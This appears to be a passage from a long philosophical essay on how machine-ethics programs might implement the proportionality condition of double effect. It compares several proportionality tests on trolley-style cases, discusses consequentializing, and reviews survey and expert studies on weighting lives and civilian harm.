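Parfit ends by arguing that giving each person equal weight leads to saving more people. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon developed a similar argument that doesn't add up losses. One life against one life is a tie. If adding a second person to one side still leaves a tie, that person's life has made no difference, which seems to deny that it matters equally. This reasoning could support a proportionality test that pairs each harm with a different good and uses any unmatched lives to break the tie.

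*Each Counts for One* (Muñoz, 2024) argues that treating people equally doesn't by itself justify counting lives. Equal treatment requires that the verdict stay the same if two people swap places. Counting lives also requires that one extra person always break a tie. A committee that acts only when unanimous gives each member the same veto, but one member changing sides need not break a deadlock. Taurek's view treats people as equals in this way. A program that counts lives therefore needs both assumptions, but Bonnemains and colleagues state only the first. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang, 2024) observes that solutions like Scanlon's have not persuaded critics, and offers another.

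*Save the Five* argues for Parfit's conclusion from a premise that Taurek's supporters could accept, which is that we should improve one person's chance of survival if this affects nobody else. In the example, six people each have a number on a die that was rolled yesterday. The person whose number came up will be alone on a small island and the other five will be on a bigger one, but the rescuer doesn't know the result. For each person, the rescuer could plan to save them only if their number came up or only if it didn't. The second plan gives that person much better odds and changes nothing for the others. Choosing it for all six has the same result as sending the ship to the bigger island.

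Each step improves one person's prospects and worsens nobody's, so the argument applies the Pareto rule to chances and needs no interpersonal comparison. The argument no longer applies directly once the rescuer knows who is where. But *Save the Five* argues that a trivial discovery, such as learning that the person on the small island comes second alphabetically, could hardly cancel the duty to save the five. Knowing the six people well might make a difference, but a program that represents them only as "person 1" and "person 2" would lack that information.

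Taurek did not object to people agreeing in advance to save the larger number, if none of them knew which group they would be in and the policy gave each of them the best chance. A designer who writes a rule before any emergency could appeal to such an agreement. But people's chances of being in the larger group are not always equal. A railway inspector who always works alone would gain little from a rule that diverts trolleys away from groups, and would be more likely to die because of it. To justify the rule to that inspector, the designer would have to compare the inspector's loss with other people's gains.

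## Do the tests differ from consequentialism in their verdicts?

Two methods can start from the same information and reach different verdicts, so a test that has to weigh one person's loss against another's gain, as utilitarianism does, may still disagree with utilitarianism. One way to check is to run several tests on the same cases, with the same utilities, and compare their verdicts with a utilitarian's.

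### Five tests on five cases

Suppose a death counts as 100, a lost leg as 20 and a headache as 0.001. In each of these hypothetical cases, the agent can only act or do nothing, the harm is a side effect, and every loss or gain falls on a different person. The tests are:

- **Net sum:** the good minus the harm must be above 0.
- **Ratio:** the good must be at least twice the harm.
- **EachForOne:** every single harm must be matched or exceeded by some single good.
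- **Lives first:** the number of lives decides, and anything else counts only if lives are tied.
- **Relevance:** a claim counts only if it is at least one tenth as strong as the strongest claim against it, and the good that counts must then exceed the harm that counts.

| Case | Net sum | Ratio | EachForOne | Lives first | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dies, five saved | 500 − 100 = 400, passes | 500 ÷ 100 = 5, passes | 100 matches 100, passes | 5 − 1 = 4, passes | 500 > 100, passes |
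| 1,000 die, 1,001 saved | 100,100 − 100,000 = 100, passes | 100,100 ÷ 100,000 = 1.001, fails | 100 matches 100, passes | 1,001 − 1,000 = 1, passes | 100,100 > 100,000, passes |
| Five die, one saved | 100 − 500 = −400, fails | 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2, fails | 100 matches 100, passes | 1 − 5 = −4, fails | 100 < 500, fails |
| One dies, 200,000 headaches prevented | 200 − 100 = 100, passes | 200 ÷ 100 = 2, passes | 0.001 < 100, fails | 0 − 1 = −1, fails | 0.001 < 10, so headaches don't count; 0 < 100, fails |
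| One dies, six legs saved | 120 − 100 = 20, passes | 120 ÷ 100 = 1.2, fails | 20 < 100, fails | 0 − 1 = −1, fails | 20 > 10, so legs count; 120 > 100, passes |

All five tests give the same verdict on the first row, which has the same numbers as the switch case, but no two give the same verdicts on all of the last three rows. A program that correctly permits diverting the trolley could therefore be using any of the five, so the switch case, the field's favourite example, is a poor check on how a program judges proportion.

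With the same values, utilitarianism permits the act in exactly the rows where the act passes the net sum test. The relevance test differs from utilitarianism in one row, the ratio and lives-first tests in two, and EachForOne in three.

In these rows, the relevance and lives-first tests differ from utilitarianism only by being stricter, but they can also be more lenient. Suppose an act saves one life and gives 200,000 people a headache. The net sum is 100 − 200 = −100, so utilitarianism forbids it. The relevance test, the lives-first test and EachForOne all permit it, because under them no number of headaches, caused or prevented, can outweigh a life. The ratio test is never more lenient than the net sum, since a good that is at least twice the harm must also exceed it.

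### When the only alternative is to do nothing

The net sum matches utilitarianism in the table for a general reason. Write V for the total utility of an outcome. Measured from doing nothing, the test requires

> V(act) − V(nothing) > 0

which is the same as

> V(act) > V(nothing)

When there are only two options, an act that causes harm as a side effect passes the test exactly when acting has the better outcome. Utilitarianism permits the act in those cases and also when the outcomes tie. If acting would save five legs but kill one person as a side effect, the total is 100 − 100 = 0. Utilitarianism then permits either option, but the act fails the test, which requires a total above zero.

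If the program sums utilities, double effect permits a death as a side effect of preventing enough headaches, just as utilitarianism does. This is disappointing for someone who turned to double effect to avoid that verdict. As a guide to which harmful acts are permissible, the doctrine is then utilitarianism with added prohibitions. It forbids some acts that utilitarianism allows, such as pushing the large man, but gives no extra protection to someone who dies as a side effect.

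The verdicts that Bonnemains and colleagues published in 2016 fit this pattern. They reached four verdicts for each principle by judging both acting and doing nothing in two trolley cases. Their double-effect test agrees with their consequentialist test on three of the four verdicts and with their deontological test on two. The consequentialist and deontological tests agree on only one. Double effect and consequentialism disagree only about pushing the man, where the prohibitions apply. Four verdicts are not much evidence, and they follow from rankings that the modellers chose, but they show that the proportionality condition contributed little to the difference.

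Utilitarianism and double effect also differ over doing nothing. Utilitarianism forbids the bystander to let the five die when diverting the trolley has a better outcome, so Lindner and colleagues' utilitarian test rejects the empty plan, in which the agent does nothing, in both trolley cases. Double effect is a doctrine about when a harmful act is permissible, so it needn't require the act. Even so, Bonnemains and colleagues' double-effect test rejects doing nothing in both cases.

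Requiring a ratio does move the doctrine away from utilitarianism, even with two options. "The good must be at least twice the harm" means

> G − 2H ≥ 0

so the test works like a sum in which every harm the agent causes counts double. A utilitarian would object that a death is equally bad for the person who dies whether the agent causes it or merely fails to prevent it. A defender of double effect may well want to deny that the two count equally in deciding what to do. But the designer still has to defend the number 2.

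### When a better option is available

The match with utilitarianism ends when there is a third option, as in the earlier case of the empty track.

| Option | Who dies | Improvement on doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Five people | 0 |
| Divert towards one person | One person | 500 − 100 = 400 |
| Divert to the empty track | Nobody | 500 |

Utilitarianism permits only the diversion to the empty track, while the net-sum test permits both diversions. The other four tests have the same fault if they compare each act only with doing nothing, since killing one to save five passed all of them.

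The relevance view can avoid this if the program applies it to all the options at once, as Voorhoeve's version does. Diverting to the empty track satisfies all six people's claims to survive, so the program would choose it. A search for a less harmful way to save the five would also rule out the worse diversion.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord include a condition that seems aimed at cases like this. If an act has bad effects, the agent must prefer that the situation were different and that the act were not necessary. They summarize this by calling the act "unavoidable". Their program leaves the condition out because checking it requires difficult reasoning about hypothetical situations. The summary is stronger than the condition, since a bystander could sincerely wish that no trolley had run away and still send it towards the person instead of down the empty track.

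Double effect would still differ from utilitarianism if it included a search for less harmful ways of achieving the same good. Suppose a rescuer can take one of two routes, each of which kills one person as a side effect. One route saves five people and the other saves six different people. Neither route is a less harmful way of saving the other group, so both pass, but utilitarianism requires the rescuer to save the six. The designer would have to compare each act with the best alternative instead of with doing nothing, and reject any act that fell short, to make the sum utilitarian.

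The idea that people may sometimes do less than the best is attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of someone in moderate pain who owns two painkillers and needs both because of a built-up tolerance. Two strangers in equal pain need only one each. Giving the tablets away would relieve twice as much pain, yet it seems permissible to keep them. That permission protects the owner's interests, but the bystander who chooses the occupied track has no such interest. A net sum of good and bad effects doesn't distinguish the two kinds of permission.

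### Three ways to be distinct

Double effect might therefore differ from utilitarianism in three respects, which a designer can adopt separately:

- It can forbid using a harm as a means, even when the result would be better.
- It can permit acts that fall short of the best.
- It can refuse to add up small goods against a grave harm.

None of the five proportionality tests supplies the ban on using harm as a means. Each would treat pushing the man like diverting the trolley, so the program needs a separate condition whichever test it uses. The tests differ in the other two respects:

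| Test, measured from doing nothing | Can it permit less than the best? | Does it refuse a death for any number of headaches? | Does it allow a death to save enough legs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net sum | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ratio | Yes | No | Yes |
| EachForOne | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lives first | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relevance | Yes, unless it compares all the options | Yes | Yes |
| Utilitarianism, for comparison | No | No | Yes |

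The usual design combines a means condition with a net sum. It differs from consequentialism in the first two ways but not in the third, which matters most in cases like the power company's.

A test that does not add up headaches differs from ordinary utilitarianism, but not from every form of consequentialism. A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their outcomes, could rank outcomes first by how many people die and only then by headaches and legs. This ranking would give the same verdict as the lives-first test in every row of the two-option table, including the rows where the verdict looked least utilitarian.

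### Restating the doctrine as a ranking of outcomes

To "consequentialize" a theory that seems not to be consequentialist, philosophers look for a ranking of outcomes such that choosing the highest-ranked outcome always gives the theory's verdicts. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, described the usual method of counting the features of an act that matter morally according to the theory as part of the act's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, "a promise has been broken" becomes a bad feature of the outcome. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argued that this method can work for any plausible non-consequentialist theory.

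The method works easily for the standard trolley cases. Suppose a modeller adds the fact "someone has been used as a means" and gives it a utility of −1,000. Diverting the trolley still scores 500 − 100 = 400, but pushing the man now scores

> 500 − 100 − 1,000 = −600

so a ranking by total utility favours diverting the trolley and opposes the push. If the push would save 12 people, however, it scores 1,200 − 100 − 1,000 = 100 and passes. To match a doctrine that forbids the push however many people it would save, the modeller has to give the new fact absolute priority over deaths. Dreier's method allows for this.

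Other versions of the footbridge case are harder to restate. *The Rejection of Consequentializing* (Muñoz 2020) describes one in which a villain started the trolley in order to murder the five. Pushing the man would reduce the number of murders from five to one, so the push ranks higher if every murder counts as equally bad. For the push to rank lower, the ranking must be relative to the agent and count the agent's own murders as worse than other people's. In a further version, the agent is the villain and now regrets starting the trolley. The push would then reduce the agent's own murders from five to one, so the ranking must also count a murder committed now as worse than murders the agent has already set in motion.

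This approach ranks outcomes differently for each agent, and perhaps for each moment. Defenders argue that people have a special responsibility for their own acts, so they ought to prefer outcomes in which they don't kill. Critics find it odd that the reason not to push the man is about the agent's record. Dreier concluded in 1993 that whether a theory gives everyone the same aim matters more than whether it is consequentialist. By that standard, the means condition still sets double effect apart from utilitarianism, because it requires each agent not to use people rather than requiring everyone to minimize how often people are used.

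### Three limits on restatement

If this method worked for every theory, calling double effect consequentialist would tell us almost nothing. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that it doesn't. Brown defines a consequentialist theory as one whose permissible acts are always exactly those with the highest-ranked outcomes on a single, complete ranking. He proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three requirements:

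1. **Agent neutrality.** Different agents who face the same possible outcomes may bring about the same ones.
2. **No moral dilemmas.** At least one option is always permissible.
3. **Dominance.** If X is permissible and Y is impermissible in one choice, then Y is impermissible in every choice that includes X.

The traditional means condition violates agent neutrality. Suppose that in one outcome you use someone as a means and I use nobody, while in another I use someone and you use nobody. Under the doctrine, each of us should choose the outcome in which he or she does not use anyone, so you and I should choose differently between the same two outcomes. Brown considers ranking outcomes separately for each agent, but replies that this does not produce a single ranking. Nobody ever has to choose between an outcome as it is for you and an outcome as it is for me, so countless rankings that differ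 only in how they order those two would fit the theory equally well.

At least one program violates the ban on dilemmas. In the footbridge case, Bonnemains and colleagues' double-effect test rejects pushing the man because his death is a means, and rejects doing nothing because five deaths are not proportional to one man's survival, so the agent can't avoid acting wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proposal to represent dilemmas with a circular ranking, in which A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A, so every option is outranked by another. That needs at least three options, but the footbridge case offers only two, each of which would have to outrank the other. Suikkanen (2020), in *Consequentializing moral dilemmas*, finds at least five ways to build consequentialist theories that match theories with dilemmas, so this limit may not hold under looser definitions.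 A designer could more simply exempt doing nothing from the test.

Dominance is a problem even for a net sum with no means condition. Brown illustrates this with a theory that permits any outcome with at least 80% of the welfare of the best available outcome. If the options are worth 120, 100 and 80, the minimum is 96, so the theory permits 100 and forbids 80. If the options are worth 100, 80 and 60, the minimum is 80, so it permits both 100 and 80. A consequentialist ranking that placed the 100 option above the 80 option in the first case would have to do so in the second, since both options are available in each.

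A sum measured from doing nothing behaves the same way. Suppose ten people are in danger, and an agent can act so that either nine or four survive. If six would survive without help, the test permits the first option and forbids the second. If only two would survive without help, it permits both. The outcomes the agent can bring about are the same in both cases, and only the baseline has changed. So by Brown's definition, double effect with a net sum is not consequentialist, even without the means condition.

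The relevance view fails dominance too, at least as a rule for choosing whom to save. In the earlier cycle, an agent who could save either six legs or 41 fingers had to save the fingers. Once a dying person was also present, the agent had to save the legs, although saving the fingers was still possible. So did Brown's version of a theory that rules out an option only when another is better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose three outcomes give Ann and Ben these benefits:

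| Outcome | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 0 |

When all three are available, the theory permits P and Q but forbids R, because P is better than R for Ann and no worse for Ben. If P is unavailable, the theory permits both Q and R. The HERA library's Pareto-inspired principle has the same structure, so it also does not meet Brown's definition.

These results don't show that all of the tests are deontological. Only welfare matters in the theory that accepts 80% of the best outcome, and Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, treats such "satisficing" theories as versions of consequentialism. Brown says there is no uniquely correct definition of consequentialism. If permission to do less than the best is enough to make a theory non-consequentialist, a program can qualify by letting a bystander choose the occupied track over the empty one,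 which is a poor reason to prefer double effect. The means condition is a better reason, because it protects the person whom the agent would otherwise use.

### What matching verdicts leave out

Whether double effect is "really" consequentialist therefore depends on the definition used. It is more useful to ask whether a particular test would give different verdicts from utilitarianism if both used the same utilities. The table of cases shows whether they differ.

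A consequentialist theory can also be restated as a non-consequentialist one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone could turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory by stipulating that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximizes pleasure. If almost any theory can be made to look like almost any other in this way, a successful restatement is little evidence of what makes an act wrong.

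In later work, Dreier accepted much of this. He argued that theories with the same verdicts are notational variants, like the same temperature written in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Schroeder replies that moral theories are also meant to explain their verdicts. Pushing the man might be wrong on one theory because it treats him as a tool, and on another because it leads to a worse outcome. Two such theories could give the same verdict in every case but for different reasons.

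Muñoz raises a related objection to people who restate the doctrine because they find consequentialism compelling. If we look only at what happens after the push, one death is better than five. A ranking that opposes the push must therefore count the act itself as bad, whatever its effects. Muñoz argues that consequentialism is appealing because of the idea that acting is just a way of producing results. Anyone who says that killing is worse than letting die, even when killing leads to fewer deaths, has already rejected that idea. This objection does not apply to someone who uses a ranking only as a modelling tool.

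A programmer might want such a tool to deal with uncertainty. The philosopher Seth Lazar restates a non-consequentialist theory as a ranking so that he can apply decision theory, the standard mathematics of choice under risk, to it. If using someone has a utility of −1,000, a program can treat a 10% chance of doing so as −100. But if the fact that someone is used has absolute priority, the program has the same problem with tiny risks as the lexical tests. Schroeder warns economists and decision theorists against assuming that a model with a consequentialist structure can represent a non-consequentialist theory.

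The explanation can also affect later verdicts when someone revises the program. Suppose one program has a separate means condition and another has a penalty of 1,000 for using someone. Both forbid pushing the man to save five. A new designer then decides that a death should count as 300 instead of 100, and leaves everything else alone. In the program with the penalty, the push now scores

> 1,500 − 300 − 1,000 = 200

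and passes. The program with a separate means condition still forbids it, because that condition never depended on how much a life was worth.

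## How people and experts judge proportion

A designer who can't decide whether a death should count as 100 or 300 could ask other people. Psychologists have asked a few thousand participants about cases with different numbers of deaths and rescues, and other researchers have asked lawyers and army officers similar questions. The most informative cases are those where the tests give different results. Every test permits killing one person as a side effect of saving five, so judgments about that case don't help the designer choose between them.

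### Whether the ratio or the margin matters

Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared ratios with margins directly in *Beyond killing one to save five*. In their first study, 110 people recruited online each read about one plan to save people from a terrorist attack. Most versions of the plan required the death of one or more bystanders. Participants rated how confident they were that the planner should go ahead, from −5 to 5, and the researchers counted any rating above 0 as approval.

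| Plan | Margin | Ratio | Average rating | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill 99, save 100 | 1 | 1.01 | −2.23 | 27% |
| Kill 1, save 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.11 | 48% |
| Kill 1, save 100 | 99 | 100 | 2.20 | 80% |

All three plans would count as proportionate under a net sum, EachForOne or a test that puts lives first. Killing one to save two and killing 99 to save 100 would also get the same result under a fixed margin, because each plan saves one more person than it kills, yet participants rated the first much higher. Only the first would meet a minimum ratio of two people saved for each person killed.

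The researchers then kept the ratio at 2 and changed the margin. They asked 135 people about plans that would kill 1, 10 or 100 people and save twice as many. The average ratings were −0.16, 0.00 and 0.27, and did not differ significantly. Another 129 people read a more detailed story in which Bob can stop a missile from hitting a house, but the explosion will, as a side effect, kill half as many people in a field below. Approval was between 77% and 80% whatever the numbers. Both studies were too small to rule out a modest effect of the margin, but it is clearly weaker than the effect of the ratio, if it exists at all.

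These results fit a ratio test, but they also fit a sum in which each extra life adds less than the one before. On a hypothetical scale where one life counts as 1, ten lives as 2 and 100 lives as 3, two lives count as about 1.3, 20 as 2.3 and 200 as 3.3. The surplus is about 0.3 in all three cases with a ratio of 2. People may well value lives roughly this way. Engelmann and Waldmann point out in *Moral Reasoning with Multiple Effects* that in earlier research by the psychologists Cohen and Ahn, the number of people or things in a group had a relatively small effect on the value participants gave the group.

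Ryazanov and colleagues interpret their results as evidence for threshold deontology, with thresholds that differ between people. If everyone in the first study had a fixed threshold, 27% would accept a ratio of 1.01, another 21% would need a ratio between 1.01 and 2, and 32% would need one between 2 and 100. The remaining 20% would need more than 100 or would never approve. These shares are rough because each plan had only about 27 raters, and the first share could be anywhere from 14% to 46%. Nobody rated more than one plan, so the study doesn't show any individual changing their mind as the ratio rises.

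Approval of killing one person to save two was 49% in the second group's terrorist story and 80% in the missile story. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because people judge detailed cases differently from abstract ones. But in the terrorist story the plan requires the bystander's death, while in the missile story the people in the field just happen to be under the explosion. Quinn's version of double effect would also predict lower approval in the terrorist story, because it requires a greater benefit when the agent uses the victims. The stories differ both in detail and in whether the victims are used, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

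### Uncertain harms and uncertain benefits

In a larger study of the missile case, with 616 participants, Ryazanov and colleagues varied how likely the explosion was to kill anyone. For example, some people considered a 1% chance of killing 100 to save five, while others considered certainly killing one to save five. Their average ratings were 3.2 and 2.8. Across the whole study, the probability of harm had no detectable effect if the expected number of deaths stayed the same. This fits a program that multiplies each harm by its probability, but not one that ignores every risk below, say, 2%.

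Approval still rose with the ratio of the expected number saved to the expected number killed, from 72% at a ratio of 1.25 to 74% at 2 and 88% at 5. Most people therefore accepted killing four to save five when the deaths were a side effect. If they have a threshold for such cases, it isn't far above a ratio of 1, above which a plain sum favors acting.

People were more reluctant when the benefit was uncertain. Another 603 participants judged cases in which the explosion would certainly kill someone but the missile might miss the house anyway. More people were at risk when the missile was less likely to hit, which kept the expected ratio the same. Approval still rose from 40% when the missile had a 1% chance of hitting to 84% when it was certain to hit. Neither an expected sum nor an expected ratio reproduces this pattern.

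One explanation Ryazanov and colleagues offer is that the duty not to kill is strict, while the duty to help leaves people some choice about whom to help and how. It may also matter that with a 1% chance of a hit, Bob will most likely kill someone for nothing. A program could match these answers by requiring both a ratio and a minimum chance that the act is needed. Cataldo's five factors include the certainty of the bad effect but not that of the good one, which the participants seem to have cared about more.

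### Saving people and improving their lives

The experiments on ratios all compare lives saved with lives lost. Engelmann and Waldmann also varied the kind of benefit, while ten people, animals or plants die as a side effect in every version of their story. In one version, a prime minister redirects a river to a village suffering from drought, and ten people in another village die of thirst. The river either saves 1, 5, 20 or 100 villagers from death or greatly improves the health and lifespan of villagers who were already fine. The researchers analysed answers from 432 people, who rated how justified the act was from 1 to 10.

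The kind of benefit had the largest effect on ratings. People found it far more justified to save lives than to improve them, and the kind of benefit explained about four times as much of the variation in ratings as the number of people helped. This result is consistent with any test that gives weight to how serious a need is, including one that adds up suitably chosen utilities.

Ratings also rose with the number of people helped, but without an obvious jump at the point where the good overtakes the harm. Killing ten to save 20 saves more people than it kills, unlike killing ten to save five, yet the ratings for these two cases didn't differ significantly. Only the case of saving one person was rated significantly lower than saving 20 or 100. A program that returns only yes or no can't represent this gradual change, although a person who has to act must also choose one or the other.

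When the river only improved lives, the number of people who benefited made no significant difference. This is weak evidence for the relevance view's claim that lesser benefits don't add up against deaths, because the researchers found no reliable difference between the effect of numbers here and their effect when the river saved lives. A much longer, healthier life is also a far larger benefit than a cured headache, so the result may not apply to minor benefits.

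Research on health care gives further support for limits on adding up claims. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2022) review studies in which the public refused to add up claims fully, as did most respondents in Voorhoeve's earlier survey. They also review cases in which people refused to give priority to the most severe cases, which is harder to reconcile with a test that gives stronger claims more weight.

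Engelmann and Waldmann then tested whether summed utilities could predict the ratings. They asked 250 other people to value groups of people, fish and roses in different conditions, relative to a healthy chimpanzee set at 1,000. They used these answers to calculate a total utility for each act, comparing what happened with the act to what would have happened without it. The totals explained 43% of the variation in average ratings across the 24 versions. Summing therefore accounts for a substantial part of people's judgement, but the rest of the variation has some other source, such as measurement error or a concern that the utilities leave out.

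*How to weigh lives* (Engelmann and Waldmann, 2022) presents a computational model of judgements about acts with several outcomes. Engelmann's doctoral thesis, *The role of causal representations in moral judgment* (2022), reports a model that uses the utilities people assign to an act's consequences to predict whether they find the act permissible. The model accounted well for the answers in two experiments. This doesn't show that people are utilitarians, because a supporter of double effect could use the same calculation for the proportionality condition and keep the other three conditions.

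### When the numbers suggest a bad motive

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, combined a sum of lives with a judgement about intention. They asked 100 people recruited online about 11 versions of the switch case, with one, two or five strangers or the agent's brother on each track. Participants said whether diverting the trolley was permissible and whether the agent did it in order to kill the people on the side track. The model's prediction is

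> permissibility = 0.8 × intention score + 0.2 × lives score

The intention score falls as observers become more confident that the agent meant to harm someone. The lives score depends on d, the number of lives saved minus the number lost:

> lives score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.3d))

Killing one person to save five gets a lives score of 0.77, while killing five to save one gets 0.23. The model multiplies this score by 0.2, so the difference adds only about 0.11 to permissibility. The numbers of people saved and killed also affect the intention score, so their total effect is larger. Someone who diverts a trolley away from one person and towards five appears to want to kill. Cataldo similarly reads Aquinas as treating disproportionate force as evidence of a bad intention.

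The model's predictions correlated with the answers at 0.97. A simpler version that dropped two parameters, including the 0.8 weight, still reached 0.95, so the experiment doesn't establish that intention counts four times as much as lives. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the ratio of lives saved to lives lost from the effect of the margin between them, because at least one track always had just one person on it, so a higher ratio always came with a higher margin.

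Programmers should be wary of using this formula beyond the cases it fits. If observers are certain that the agent intends harm, the intention score is almost zero and the lives score can add at most 0.2. The formula then predicts that only about 21% of people would permit the act, however many lives it saved. But 80% of participants in the terrorist study approved of a plan that required killing one person to save 100. The gap is very large, though the questions differed, since one was about what is permissible and the other about what the planner should do.

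A program that scores every death at −1, as is common, can't reproduce participants' judgments about saving the agent's brother. They found it permissible to save him even if two strangers died as a result, though less so as the number of strangers grew. In the best-fitting model, an agent who follows the norm of favouring loved ones values a brother as much as 30 strangers.

People may also want a compromise between killing and refusing to kill. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* uses a trolley-like dilemma that allows compromises and varies how many people must die to save others. Participants made compromise judgements, which changed with the number of deaths required to save lives. If each death would save three people, someone who only counts lives would make as many of these trades as possible, while someone who follows an absolute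 ban on killing would make none. Someone who chooses half of them must therefore give later deaths more weight or follow some other principle.

### How far experts agree

Military planners have to turn judgements like these into numbers, such as the casualty cut-offs that determine who approves a strike. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested how reliably people apply the legal rule against excessive civilian harm. They compared legal and moral experts from 11 countries, military officers from two countries and members of the public. They looked at whether experts agreed with one another, whether answers changed with relevant facts, and whether irrelevant influences biased those answers.

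The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* describes a study in which 289 academics, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 US citizens considered two wartime scenarios and said how much civilian harm would be legitimate. The academics and officers understood the principle of proportionality in the abstract and responded well to the relevant facts, but neither group reached reasonable agreement in its judgements. Members of the public responded less well to the relevant facts. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers, which suggests that an officer's country can affect the answer as well as the facts of the attack.

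Experts can give the same relative weight to a target's importance and still disagree about how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Suppose one officer would accept five civilian deaths for a minor target and 20 for a major one, while another would accept 50 and 200. Both accept four times as many deaths for the major target. But if a strike on the major target would kill 30 civilians, the first officer would call it excessive and the second would not.

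Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, described the missing number as a coefficient that converts military value into permitted civilian deaths. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he told the Israel Democracy Institute. Arkin's governor requires this coefficient. An ordinal test has a similar problem, because it still has to rank 30 civilian deaths above or below the destruction of a headquarters.

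*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* reports an experiment in which 331 legal experts judged the proportionality of targeted killings. Their judgements also responded to facts that the law treats as relevant. This finding could help in choosing a program's inputs, but it doesn't show how much weight each should get.

Two responses to the disagreement give up on finding the number. Amichai Cohen, who directs a programme on national security at the Israel Democracy Institute, recommends focusing on how an army decides to attack and how it investigates afterwards. A program could support this by recording its estimates and the alternatives it considered. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article about the same study, argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can offer practical guidance, and it turns to virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person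 acting. A program could compute little from this approach, though it may help to train commanders.

The disagreement shows that experts don't already share a ratio. They might still settle on one, since people often accept a common rule without agreeing that it is ideal. They might also agree about extreme cases. A program could then forbid strikes that nearly all experts consider excessive and refer the rest to a commander.

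### Fitting a program's weights to survey answers

Someone has to choose the weights, and a survey at least replaces one designer's opinion with many people's. Other researchers can repeat the survey, and critics can see where the numbers came from. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* argues that a self-driving car's decisions should be in line with those of humans, and that simple models that assign a value to each life may be accurate enough within a small set of situations. Such models are also easy to inspect, because anyone can look up the value assigned to a child or a dog.

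A designer may reject the weights derived from people's answers. In a large road-safety survey described in the virtual-reality article, years of life saved influenced people's choices more than the number of lives saved. A program fitted to those answers would favour the young over the old, whereas Bonnemains and colleagues assume that all lives are equal. In *One life of ours equals X lives of theirs*, Mata and Vaz (2026) investigate how people compare the value of lives in different countries. If respondents valued their compatriots more, a designer would have to decide whether a military program should do the same.

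The wording of the questions also affects the weights. A designer who wanted majority support could set the minimum ratio at 1.25 based on the missile story, but would need more than 2 based on the first terrorist story. In six studies with 719 participants, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found in *Moral preference reversals* that changing how they asked for a judgement could reverse which of two acts people judged morally worse. This is more worrying, because in such cases the program has no single ranking to copy, let alone a set of utilities.

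Averaging people's answers can produce a rule that nobody supports. If half the respondents require a ratio of 1 and the other half require 10, the average is 5.5. A survey can also leave out the answer people want. When two people have equally strong claims but saving one would lead to a slightly better outcome, some respondents might prefer a lottery to any fixed rule. *Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs* (2026) examines this choice.

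Judging by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model, people's answers about whether an act is permissible already reflect their views on intention and means. If a designer fits utilities to those answers and then adds double effect's means condition separately, the program counts the same objection twice. It would be better to fit the proportionality condition only to side-effect cases in which the agent clearly means well.

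Even a perfect fit would show only that the program reproduces people's judgements. Majorities have been wrong about whose suffering matters, and Ryazanov and colleagues say that an act isn't permissible just because most people call it permissible. They treat such judgements as evidence to weigh against general principles, an approach philosophers call reflective equilibrium. *Computational ethics* proposes a computational version of this approach for designing AI systems, one that looks for coherence between people's considered judgements and the principles that govern them.

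The preference for ratios is a good candidate for this treatment. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that consistency also favours ratios, since a ratio test gives the same result for a set of identical trades as for each trade alone. But this holds whether the required ratio is 2 or 20, so consistency doesn't determine which ratio to require.
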